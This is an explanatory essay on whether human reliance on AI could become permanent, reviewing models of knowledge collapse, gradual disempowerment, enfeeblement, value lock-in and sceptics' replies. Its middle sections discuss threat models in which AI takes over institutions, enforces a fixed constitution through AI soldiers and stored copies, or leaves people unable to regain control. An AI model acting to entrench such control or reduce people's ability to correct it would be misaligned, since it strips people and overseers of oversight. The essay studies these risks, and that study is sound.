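Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider a general limit on accuracy politically unrealistic. No company wants to make its product worse while competitors improve theirs, and governments would struggle to agree on a limit or check that others kept to it. They think rules for particular professions might be easier, since some already restrict how people give advice.

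Both papers favour better pooling of what people learn. In the model, a larger group that shares its knowledge always ends up better off, because the same effort by each person adds more to the shared knowledge. A larger group is also harder to push into collapse, though this protection grows slowly with size. To withstand advice twice as accurate without collapsing, a very large community would need to roughly square the number of people who pool their knowledge, for instance from a thousand to a million. Kallel and El Louadi recommend supporting professional bodies, open repositories and universities, which a country can do without waiting for an international agreement.

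### Does effort fall so sharply?

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi call it the most important target for future measurement and say it probably varies a lot between occupations. A doctor or engineer has a licence and reputation to protect and legal duties to meet, so she may keep learning even when AI gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues say that minimum training requirements make effort in medicine less elastic. Estimates of how strongly working hours respond to pay are usually well below 1, although people might cut back more sharply on learning.

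There is some evidence of declining contributions in programming. According to Kallel and El Louadi, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. This fits the idea that people stop adding to shared knowledge when AI answers their immediate questions. But programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites, and a fall in posts does not show how much less they are learning.

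Kallel and El Louadi suggest approximating the elasticity by comparing teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times. Researchers would count public contributions, such as documentation and shared explanations, and track whether people contribute less or stop altogether. This comparison would measure only the short-term effect on visible contributions. The long-term response could be weaker if professions adopted new norms, or stronger if beginners never got into the habit of contributing.

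They also treat a decline in the accuracy of AI advice as the most distinctive prediction of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, since AI systems learn from shared human knowledge. That prediction is reasonable, but the original model holds the accuracy of AI advice fixed, so AI advice that stayed good for decades would not refute the model.

### Knowledge from older experts and from AI

In this model, each generation works once, and everyone works for the same private reward. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real generations overlap. In many societies, women past childbearing age spend much of their effort helping younger relatives, and experienced professionals similarly teach apprentices and correct mistakes. Many of these professionals benefit through their reputation or their students' success, so they would still have a reason to do this even if AI gave advice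 about particular cases.

In the model, even a small contribution of this kind prevents total collapse, though the loss is still serious. In the earlier example, a c of 1 held X at 4. If everyone else stopped contributing and older experts kept c at 0.1, X would settle at about 1.4 instead of falling to zero. Estimates of the general facts would then be within one unit of the truth 76 per cent of the time, down from 95 per cent.

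Robbins is right that such people would remove the zero-knowledge state, but they need successors, who may be scarce in forty years if beginners learn less now. A model with overlapping generations would have to include this delay, and it might show shared knowledge lasting for decades before it declined.

AI could also produce general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to all biologists. They say the model assumes that AI cannot make such contributions. That is true of the basic version, but Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse a version in which AI adds a fixed amount of knowledge in every period. In that version, zero knowledge is no longer a stable state, but more accurate personal advice still reduces human effort and leaves society with less shared knowledge than it would otherwise have.

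The word "fixed" matters because an AI system that gives better personal advice may also be better at research. Kallel and El Louadi show that shared knowledge can grow if AI adds more than people stop contributing. In a related extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI improve the pooling of human knowledge as the AI becomes more accurate. Shared knowledge still dwindles as accuracy rises without limit, unless pooling improves fast enough to offset the fall in effort.

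If AI became the main source of general knowledge, society could avoid a collapse and still become more dependent. People would have plenty of knowledge while the AI worked, but might not be able to maintain or extend it if they lost the AI. The model does not cover this possibility because it measures what people know, not whether they could have found it out themselves.

### Arthur's equation with falling quality

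Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies to people who accept AI output with little checking. The value of this practice to each user is:

U = P/C + rn

Here n is the number of people who do it, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort it takes, and r is the benefit each user gets for every person who does it. In Arthur's model, a user's natural valuation of a technology stays constant, whereas in Hila's, P falls as n grows because errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them. Hila's text allows quality to rise at first, but in the formula it falls throughout.

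Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful checking is always worth 5 to a user. For unchecked work, C is 1, r is 0.1, and P starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 with each user. When 100 people do unchecked work, P has halved to 5, but the work is worth 15 to each of them because they gain another 10 from doing what the others do. More people therefore join even as quality falls. If r is 0.02 instead, the value of unchecked work falls by 0.03 with each new user. After about 167 users, careful checking becomes the better choice and unchecked work stops spreading.

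Whether people get stuck therefore depends on whether the gain from doing what others do outweighs the loss of quality. Hila estimates neither amount. The paper also describes the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating, regardless of what others do, but everyone would be better off if all checked their work. This too assumes particular payoffs. In some jobs a person who checks carefully would be slower and lose customers, while in others an undetected error would do far more harm than the time saved is worth.

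Hila does not claim that the resulting lock-in is permanent. Mounting errors could make it unstable, and a minority who keep checking could stop everyone from drifting into careless use. Employers and governments could also change the payoffs with audits or rules on disclosing AI use. If such rules work, the dependence is on the second step of the reversibility scale.

### Which measurements would decide?

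The models use different assumptions, so no single measurement could test all three.

| Model | What follows from the equations | What the model assumes | What researchers would need to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Two stable states, and recovery if people stop delegating | People delegate whatever AI does better | How fast people regain skills after long use, and whether they delegate again |
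| Acemoglu and colleagues | Collapse if effort is elastic enough and advice accurate enough | In the basic version, shared knowledge comes only from effort made for private reward | The long-term elasticity of effort in each field |
| Hila | People keep joining if the gain from doing what others do exceeds the loss of quality | Quality falls as more people delegate | Errors in finished work, and the cost of being the one who checks |

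Recovery would be the easiest of these to study. The model of skill and delegation predicts that if people stop delegating, those with an H of 0.01 will at first improve about 13 times more slowly than those with an H of 0.5. This is unusual, because beginners in many skills improve fastest at the start. Researchers could test the prediction by withdrawing AI from groups who had relied on it for different lengths of time. If the people who had lost the most skill recovered quickly, that would seriously weaken the claim of practical irreversibility.

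The researchers would then need to restore people's access to the AI and keep observing them. In the model, people with low skill soon return to delegating and lose the skill they have regained. If people kept practising by choice, as chess players do, the dependence would be easier to reverse than it is in the model.

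## What is the argument that dependence on AI could become permanent?

People worried about permanent dependence on machines long before computers existed. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar argues that machines are evolving much faster than people and will one day rule them. He thinks that if every tool and all knowledge of how to make tools vanished at once, humanity would be extinct within six weeks. His country then bans most of its machines, destroying everything invented in the previous 271 years.

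Butler's characters act in time, but those in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) do not. They live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music and conversation. Its designers left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them, so nobody understands the whole Machine. When it begins to fail, people complain about faults such as stinking bathwater, then get used to them. Eventually the equipment that repairs the Machine fails too, and everyone who relies on the Machine dies, though a few outcasts survive on the surface.

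Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose home-made bombs killed three people, turned the fear of permanent dependence on machines into an explicit argument in his 1995 manifesto. He thought people might "drift into a position of such dependence" that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. They would let machines decide more and more because the results were better, until society became too complex for people to run. He did not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. The argument reached many more readers in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted it in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reprints the central passage.

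### Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term enfeeblement for the loss of human ability and self-direction through heavy reliance on AI. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) quotes his description of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell estimated that people have spent about a trillion years teaching and learning, or roughly ten years for each person who has ever lived. Until now, civilisation could continue only if each generation learned how to run it. If machines can run it instead, people lose their main practical reason to learn, and Russell thought the resulting loss of ability would be very hard to reverse.

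*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes how dependence on AI might become permanent. In its scenario, AI systems first handle emails and administration. As AI speeds up business, companies need more of it to keep pace and entrust it with more important decisions. In the last stage, which the paper calls "irreversible entanglement", nobody can remove AI from markets and essential infrastructure without risking collapse, and people no longer have the skills to take command.

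Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society through many small replacements of people by AI, without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and AI systems do the soldiers' work, the government needs its citizens much less.

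Protecting people in one part of society can leave them vulnerable in another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People keep their purchasing power, but they now depend for income on a government that no longer needs their work for tax revenue.

Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment can occur separately. A nation of excellent carpenters and chess players could have no influence over an economy that does not need them. The owner of a large estate may be unable to cook or drive but can still give orders to people who do.

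In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people could lose control of their lives even to AI that acted in their best interests. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which an American court appoints a guardian to make decisions for someone it considers unable to make them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about AI becoming unavailable. Their position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, warns that excessive reliance makes people less able to function independently, leaving individuals and whole countries vulnerable if a service fails or a foreign government cuts it off.

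A long outage could do great harm to a country that relied on AI, but it could also push people to end their dependence. If the AI never failed, people would avoid that harm but have less reason to stop relying on it.

### How AI might differ from earlier tools

Earlier machines took over only particular tasks. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the calculator, which does arithmetic but still needs someone to understand when and how to use it. AI can increasingly do the arithmetic and also work out when and how it should be used. When machines took over weaving, people could move to work that machines could not do. That may not be possible if AI is general enough to do the new work too, including work that requires judgement.

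Unlike washing machines and calculators, AI can also provide company. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most people can't get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from other people, but that AI can readily supply them. Krook quotes a user of Replika, a companion chatbot, who often makes decisions with it, "from the more trivial to complex problems". AI companionship could make dependence harder to reverse, because people usually have to organise with one another to change a society.

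AI might one day maintain itself. Earlier technologies needed people who understood them, so a city whose residents no longer knew how to dig wells still trained plumbers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Such AI could do all the work that an institution needs to survive, including repairs. Current AI can't do this, as people still build and run the factories that make its chips.

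AI that maintained itself would make people more dependent on it, but it would also be less likely to fail. The most dangerous AI would probably be one that, like the Machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", worked well enough for people to stop learning how to repair it but eventually broke down.

### The argument in five premises

These writers emphasise different parts of the argument. Put together, their claims run as follows:

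1. AI becomes the easier choice in nearly every task.
2. Abilities and institutions that people stop using decay.
3. People, companies and countries that abstain from AI lose out to those that do not.
4. The abilities that decay include those needed to notice the change and reverse it.
5. Nothing later disturbs the result.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that evidence for one step of such an argument does not automatically support the rest. Modest doubts about each step also add up. If each of five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent.

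### Would people choose AI for nearly everything?

Krook argues that people would let AI decide for them when they are tired or overwhelmed, or when the AI decides better than they do. As an example of the second, he cites an analysis of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving cars, which had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. If such figures held everywhere, people who insisted on driving themselves would put others at greater risk.

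Good evidence shows that people like to save effort with AI. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults say they use it mainly to save time on general tasks, which changed their role from creating work to reviewing it. But the claim that people will hand over "nearly every task" is much stronger. Krook cites a survey in which people were willing to use AI for advice about property, tax and traffic law, but not about divorce. He also relies on AI systems' scores in medical and dental exams, which don't show what people will hand over. Better evidence would come from tracking which tasks people still do themselves in the years after AI becomes cheaper and better at them.

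### Would unused abilities and institutions decay?

Experiments have found that people can do worse without AI after relying on it, but they have not shown that the loss is permanent. A whole profession could begin to decline before AI can do its work. A student who expects AI to read X-rays by the time she qualifies may decide not to become a radiologist. A hospital that expects the same may close its training programme, and the resulting shortage of radiologists gives it another reason to buy AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Researchers could look for it in applications and training budgets, but they would have to separate the effect of AI from ordinary changes in pay and demand.

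Political institutions are harder to study because no government has yet managed without its people. Kulveit and colleagues' closest comparison is with states that live mainly on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to answer to them less. This supports their argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. An AI-funded state might also remain democratic if its citizens had strong institutions before they lost their economic importance.

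### Would those who abstain lose out?

Households may use AI because it is pleasant, but competition may force companies to use it to stay in business. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more control. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly argues that a country that removed AI from its defences could leave itself open to attack.

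A country that limits AI could keep getting richer and still lose most of its influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries start with equal economies. One limits AI and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other does not and grows by 5 per cent. After a century, the country that limits AI is seven times as rich as before, but its share of their combined output has fallen from a half to about 5 per cent.

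Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction for humanity as a whole. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous while AI makes a growing share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

To test this premise, researchers would need to compare organisations that are similar except in how much they delegate to AI, and find out how far laws can protect those that delegate less. Many countries already reserve some work for licensed doctors and lawyers, even if others could do it for less. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more such rules cost companies, the harder companies will try to get round them.

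### Could people still notice and turn back?

Losing a skill is different from losing the ability to notice a problem. Someone who has forgotten how to drive, for example, can still notice that the car has stopped. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) suggests tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory and social skills so that people would notice a general decline. These records would help less if people also needed AI to interpret them.

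Losing the ability to supervise a machine is harder to notice. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) notes that a person can remain formally responsible for checking AI decisions while her practical ability to do so changes. It proposes "governable dependence" rather than as little dependence as possible, with people keeping the abilities their role still requires, such as contesting a decision or recovering from a failure. Hospitals and government departments could test for those abilities by planting errors in AI output, much as researchers gave airline pilots a faulty altimeter.

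People can reverse their dependence on AI only if they can act on the problems they notice. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation is not permanent as long as people keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On this view, a country whose citizens had forgotten how to do accounts could still recover if it could replace its AI accountants or retrain its people.

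*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* criticises Russell for concentrating on knowledge and autonomy, and argues that people could suffer a deeper loss, that of the abilities they use to find out what matters to them, commit to it and coordinate around it. A society that lost these abilities might never try to reduce its dependence on AI, even if it kept all its manuals and teachers. This is plausible but hard to test, because people can also keep relying on a technology simply because it works.

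Krook's main example of lost control is the singer Britney Spears, who lived under a conservatorship for 13 years. She continued to tour and perform during that time, and she could ask a court to end the arrangement. A civilisation under the care of AI would have no outside court to ask. But Krook concludes from the case only that people might take a long time to regain their skills. That would make the dependence hard to reverse rather than permanent, although the opening of his paper calls the decline of autonomy "irrevocable".

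### Why might nothing disturb the result?

Few social arrangements have lasted even a thousand years. The Nazis planned an empire that would last that long, and it lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have made governments unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour different values, and rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *When Autonomy Breaks* do not explain in detail why these would not destabilise an AI-dependent society. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios like theirs also leave out organised opposition.

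MacAskill gives the most detailed argument, although it is about the persistence of values and power, not dependence. He argues that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles. In his view, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, would remove many of the causes of change, and he describes several ways this could happen.

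Suppose that one government dominated the world and wanted to keep its constitution forever. It could train an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, give that system control of AI police and soldiers, and store copies in many places. If later versions drifted from the original purpose, the government could restart an original copy and ask it for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that copies protect against random errors. If each of three copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading a rule, at least two would misread it about 0.03 per cent of the time.

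Societies change partly because children don't fully share their parents' values. People will probably be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and may eventually be able to choose those of their children. A dictator could then rule a population that never wanted to rebel, and wouldn't need to spy on it. MacAskill points out that a society without a dictator could also stop its values from changing if each generation designed the next to share its moral views. Very long lives could also slow change, because the same people would remain in charge.

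People might become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of his faith no matter what evidence he later saw. People would not want to undo some changes, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher combined with a wish to keep that wish.

Societies could face fewer disruptions in the future. If a society had already made nearly every possible discovery, new inventions would no longer upset it. Better forecasts and defences would protect it from floods and epidemics. War would also cause less change if one power ruled the world, or if defending territory became much easier than conquering it.

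### Could comfort do this without anyone enforcing it?

Some of the mechanisms MacAskill describes could start with ordinary choices, such as relying on AI for comfort, even though people who do this aren't usually trying to keep power or make anyone's values permanent.

Comfort could easily lead to AI-run institutions, because people would let AI run pensions, hospitals and power stations if it ran them well. But an AI system that served people's comfort would presumably change its rules when they asked, unless somebody had decided that it should refuse. Without that decision, the arrangement would last only as long as nobody wanted to reverse it.

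Designed successors are a more plausible route to permanent dependence. Parents who could choose their children's temperament might prefer contented children to restless ones, and companies already have a reason to make agreeable AI assistants. Even without coordination, these choices could produce a population less likely to object to dependence. But that would happen only if most parents had similar tastes, and some might prefer adventurous, argumentative children.

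If people could modify their own preferences, someone who felt uneasy about relying on AI could remove the unease instead of relying on AI less. If she also removed any wish to have the unease back, she would probably never reconsider. MacAskill doesn't discuss this case, but it follows the same pattern as his example of the zealot. Both self-modification of this kind and designing children's preferences depend on technology that doesn't exist.

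People would prevent many disruptions, such as floods and epidemics, because of the harm they cause. They might also reduce scientific upheaval unintentionally. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that most AI research tools help scientists solve problems faster within existing theories. This makes those theories more productive, so scientists give up more by abandoning them. The paper warns that researchers could become comfortable enough to stop exploring alternatives.

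Shared beliefs could also become fixed without enforcement. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and AI systems that learn from one another's opinions. With N participants, and with λ₁ and λ₂ measuring how much the people and the AI systems trust each other, the critical point is:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

In simulations, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth at a value of 0.9 but settled on something false every time at 1.1. With 101 participants, trust of only 0.1 in each direction reaches the critical point. Real people can check some beliefs against experience, so the model probably applies best to questions that experience doesn't clearly answer. Whether society could manage without AI may be one of those questions if nobody tries.

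Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the world's values might even stabilise by default if society had made all its major inventions, people no longer aged, AI reliably pursued any goal people gave it, and no goal gave its followers a competitive advantage. People have ordinary reasons to pursue the first three of these conditions. The authors say they are arguing mainly about what is feasible, not what is likely.

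Technology that keeps a society's values stable would not necessarily preserve dependence on AI, because the society could use it to preserve a rule that every generation must learn medicine and engineering without AI. MacAskill's mechanisms could make an arrangement last, but they don't explain why people would choose one that left them helpless without AI.

### Would the risk keep falling?

In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", leaders use each period in power to secure a longer one. Dependence on AI could become permanent in a similar way if each period of reliance made the next interruption less likely. The more people relied on AI, the more they would spend on spare power stations and backup systems, and the fewer would remember living without it.

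Dependence can become permanent only if the risk of interruption keeps falling quickly, because even a small constant risk would eventually end it. With a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, dependence has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting for 1,000 years. But if the chance of its ending is one in four during the first ten years, one in eight during the next twenty, one in sixteen during the following forty, and so on, it has a 58 per cent chance of never ending.

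Lock-in also becomes more likely over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. With comfort, each generation would have to resist the same temptation. If each had a 5 per cent chance of giving up its last means of return, there would be a 92 per cent chance that one of the first 50 generations would do so. This calculation assumes that a state without any means of return exists, which remains to be shown.

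### A power that takes over, or values that win

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reviews MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson thinks MacAskill conflates two ways in which values could stop changing. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world and prevents anyone from departing from them. In the other, many competitors keep evolving in a stable environment until the values that help them compete become the most common.

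Hanson thinks AI is unlikely to fix a society's values permanently, as MacAskill warns it could. He argues that immortality alone does not keep values fixed, because cities, nations and companies can outlive any person and still change their values. Software can also last indefinitely, but programmers keep changing it, and it works less well over time. Hanson thinks MacAskill's scenario would require an AI system to become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, which he considers improbable. He also expects that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

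Dependence through comfort does not require anyone to take over, so it seems closer to Hanson's second possibility. But competition rewards a company for using AI that makes it more productive, whether or not its staff have an easier life. If AI sometimes failed, a company or country that had kept its human skills could gain an advantage during those failures. Competition would therefore spread dependence only where the everyday gains from delegating to AI were larger than the losses when it failed.

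The argument for permanence says that competition will force everyone to rely on AI, but continued competition could later undo that dependence. The argument therefore holds only if competition stops once dependence has spread, or continues without ever favouring people who can manage without AI. The second is possible if AI becomes better than people at everything, including recovering from its own failures, but it is much less plausible if AI still needs human help.

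Ending the competition deliberately would have its own dangers. Kulveit and colleagues want countries to coordinate limits on AI, because a country that limits AI alone may lose influence to countries that don't. But Hanson thinks central powers strong enough to regulate competition would make values converge much faster. A world authority that protected human skills from competition might therefore gain the power to lock in its own values.

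## Why do sceptics doubt it?

Most sceptics accept that people will rely heavily on AI, but doubt that this will do much harm, reach everyone or last forever. They make at least six replies to the argument for permanent dependence, some stronger than others.

### People have worried about this before

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of a god who offers writing to an Egyptian king as an aid to memory. The king replies that people will stop practising their memories and mistake the appearance of understanding for actual understanding. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (2025), points out that the story survives because Plato wrote it down.

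Similar alarms have followed many later inventions. In 1941, an American paediatrician concluded that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, but few people now think radio ruined that generation. The psychologist Amy Orben describes the case in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020).

Pocket calculators are a closer comparison with AI. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined 79 reports on school pupils. Those who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally did at least as well with pencil and paper as those who did not. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 later studies. Pupils' skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When they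 took the tests without calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had hindered them.

But these pupils went to schools that kept teaching arithmetic. In 2008, an American government panel reviewed the 11 most rigorous studies and found that calculators had little or no effect on calculation skills. None of the studies had lasted more than a year, though, and all but one were at least 20 years old. Many schools also make pupils practise without calculators. England, for example, stopped letting 11-year-olds use them in national mathematics tests in 2014. The research shows that a tool need not destroy a skill that schools insist on teaching. Schools could insist on unaided writing and reasoning too, but that would be harder to enforce, because a chatbot can do nearly all of a pupil's homework.

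False alarms are also less common than they seem. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment, and judged that only four were false alarms that regulators had acted on. But most of the 88 cases involved physical hazards, and warnings about effects on people's minds may well have a worse record.

The *Phaedrus* is an odd choice for sceptics, because the king was partly right. Appiah notes that poets in oral cultures knew whole epics by heart, and that writing made this unnecessary. No literate society has gone back to relying on memory, so writing belongs on the last step of the reversibility scale. The king didn't foresee how much people would gain, including reliable history, written law and science. His mistake is a reason to doubt that dependence on AI would be bad, but it isn't a reason to doubt that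 the dependence would last.

### Nobody can make a pencil

Appiah argues that all complex societies depend on other people's knowledge. He uses the well-known example of a pencil, which takes foresters, miners, chemists and many other people to make, none of whom could do it alone. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because botanists and gardeners knew the difference. Someone who asks AI to check a contract may likewise be relying on expertise they lack, as people already do when they hire a lawyer.

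Appiah thinks most deskilling is harmless. Telegraph operators' skills disappeared with the telegraph lines, and few people miss scrubbing laundry by hand. Deskilling can even open a trade to more people. In the 1970s, the sociologist Richard Sennett studied a Boston bakery where Greek men judged the bread by sight and smell, burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs. By the 1990s, a mixed group of men and women ran the bakery from a touch screen. They earned less and knew they weren't really bakers, but many more people could do the job.

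New skills also replace old ones. The economist David Autor (2024) notes that shoeing horses and setting type once paid well, and that oncologists and software engineers did not exist until particular inventions created a need for them. When paper mills moved from manual to computer control, some operators used the time they saved to anticipate problems.

Appiah worries about erosive deskilling, in which basic abilities waste away with no compensating gain, and constitutive deskilling, in which people lose judgement, imagination or empathy. But he points out that not everyone needs to keep a skill that society uses only in emergencies. A fleet, for example, may need only a few sailors who can use a sextant.

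This defence works less well if the specialist is a machine. If a village baker forgets how to do carpentry, the village still has a carpenter, who practises every day because people pay her to. If a machine takes over every trade in the village, there may soon be nobody who can do any of them. Under the ordinary division of labour, people keep skills alive as a by-product of earning a living, and AI could end this.

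Trade also makes people depend on each other. A baker needs a doctor and the doctor needs bread, so neither can easily ignore the other. If AI did most work, its owners might need very little that ordinary customers could do, and those customers could lose their influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Reserve skills could still keep dependence from becoming irreversible, but somebody has to pay to maintain them. Appiah suggests regular drills in which staff must challenge the machine, much as airline pilots train in simulators. He also explains that organisations might neglect these drills because the better an automated system works, the less its supervisors practise and the less anyone sees the need. A navy has a reason to keep practising because it may face an enemy, whereas an accounting firm sees only the cost of the drills, at least until something goes wrong.

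### Adoption takes decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, not years. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A better model can appear overnight, but a hospital still has to retrain staff, change its procedures and work out who is liable for mistakes. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI's effects will be minor.

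The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued in 2025 that people confuse access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024. Some institutions hardly change at all. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

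More recent figures are mixed. Big Technology, a business newsletter, cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that 55.9 per cent of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. But spending on AI use had not grown in August or September, and in a survey by the research firm Gartner only 13 per cent of chief information officers thought their organisations had got significant value from it.

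Programming is the field where AI has spread fastest. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a July 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He describes their work as three roughly equal parts, which are deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. He says AI has reduced the time spent writing code, and the other two parts have expanded to fill it. Narayanan was talking about jobs, but his point also bears on dependence, because people who spend their days choosing goals and checking results are practising some of the abilities they would need to notice that AI was failing them.

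Narayanan and his co-authors have since added qualifications. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described institutions as an important source of stability but said they need serious reform. They also called resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

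Slow adoption can still lead to irreversible dependence. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another 20 years to supply half. During that time, owners redesigned their buildings and trained workers around the new motors. No industrial country could now give up electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions adapt to new technologies, but adapting also makes institutions dependent on them.

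Air traffic control is an equally awkward example, because the inertia that slows the adoption of new technology also makes old technology hard to remove. A hospital that took 30 years to build its work around AI might need just as long to stop relying on it. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, makes the related objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, this does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

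A convenient product can also bypass some of the speed limits on adoption. Few ChatGPT users chose reasoning models when they had to select them from a menu. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which automatically switched to a reasoning model for questions it classified as needing one. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the use of reasoning models rose dramatically, although users had learned nothing new and made no decision.

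Slow adoption does give people time to keep their options open, but they may not use it. Narayanan told Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media, and companies may be quicker. In *Up the Stack* (2026), Narayanan and Kapur observe that business customers can now switch between AI models cheaply, and they expect AI developers to create switching costs deliberately. Those costs would tie customers to a supplier rather than society to AI, but they would also make it harder to give up AI altogether.

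### AI could teach people to manage without it

AI may be the first convenience technology that can help people do without it. Washing machines and cars did not help restore the hand-washing skills and tramlines they replaced, but AI could tutor beginners, interview the last practitioners of a craft, and fill gaps in their records.

There is some evidence that AI can help people learn. Appiah describes a randomised trial in a large physics course at Harvard in which students took one lesson from a skilled instructor and another from a specially built AI tutor. They learned much more, and worked faster, with the AI tutor. AI can also recover knowledge that people thought was lost. In 2024, three young researchers won the main prize in the Vesuvius Challenge by using machine learning to read more than 2,000 characters inside a scroll that the eruption of Vesuvius had burned to charcoal in AD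 79.

Recovery would be much faster if each expert could teach more people. In the earlier example, a country with 100 experts left took 25 years to train 100,000, because each expert could teach only three apprentices at a time. If AI did the routine teaching, so that each expert could supervise 30, the number of experts would multiply by 31 every five years and reach 96,100 after ten years.

How much an AI tutor helps people go back to doing a task themselves depends on why they want to. It helps most if the AI works well and they simply want the skill. Even then, the tutor will usually also do the task for them if they ask. Appiah suspects the Harvard students used their AI tutor well because they faced supervised exams without it. The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot learned less.

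If the AI becomes unavailable, people lose both the system that did the work and the one that could have taught them to do it. They would need to have prepared by printing lessons or saving a copy of a model. Appiah notes that a language model is a fixed set of numbers that a person could download to a laptop. A saved model would still work after a supplier's bankruptcy or a foreign government's ban, but not during a long power cut. It would also do little for a hospital that needed trained staff the same afternoon.

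The hardest case is when people want to stop relying on AI because they no longer trust it. Someone who has forgotten how to do accounts can't easily tell whether an AI system is teaching her accounting correctly. She can test some lessons by seeing whether they work. She would discover a bad bread recipe within hours, but she might not notice a bad lesson in diagnosing a rare disease for years. She could also compare several models, or use an old copy from before the trouble began, though models that learned from similar data may share the same errors. Human experts would be the best check, but a deeply dependent society would lack them.

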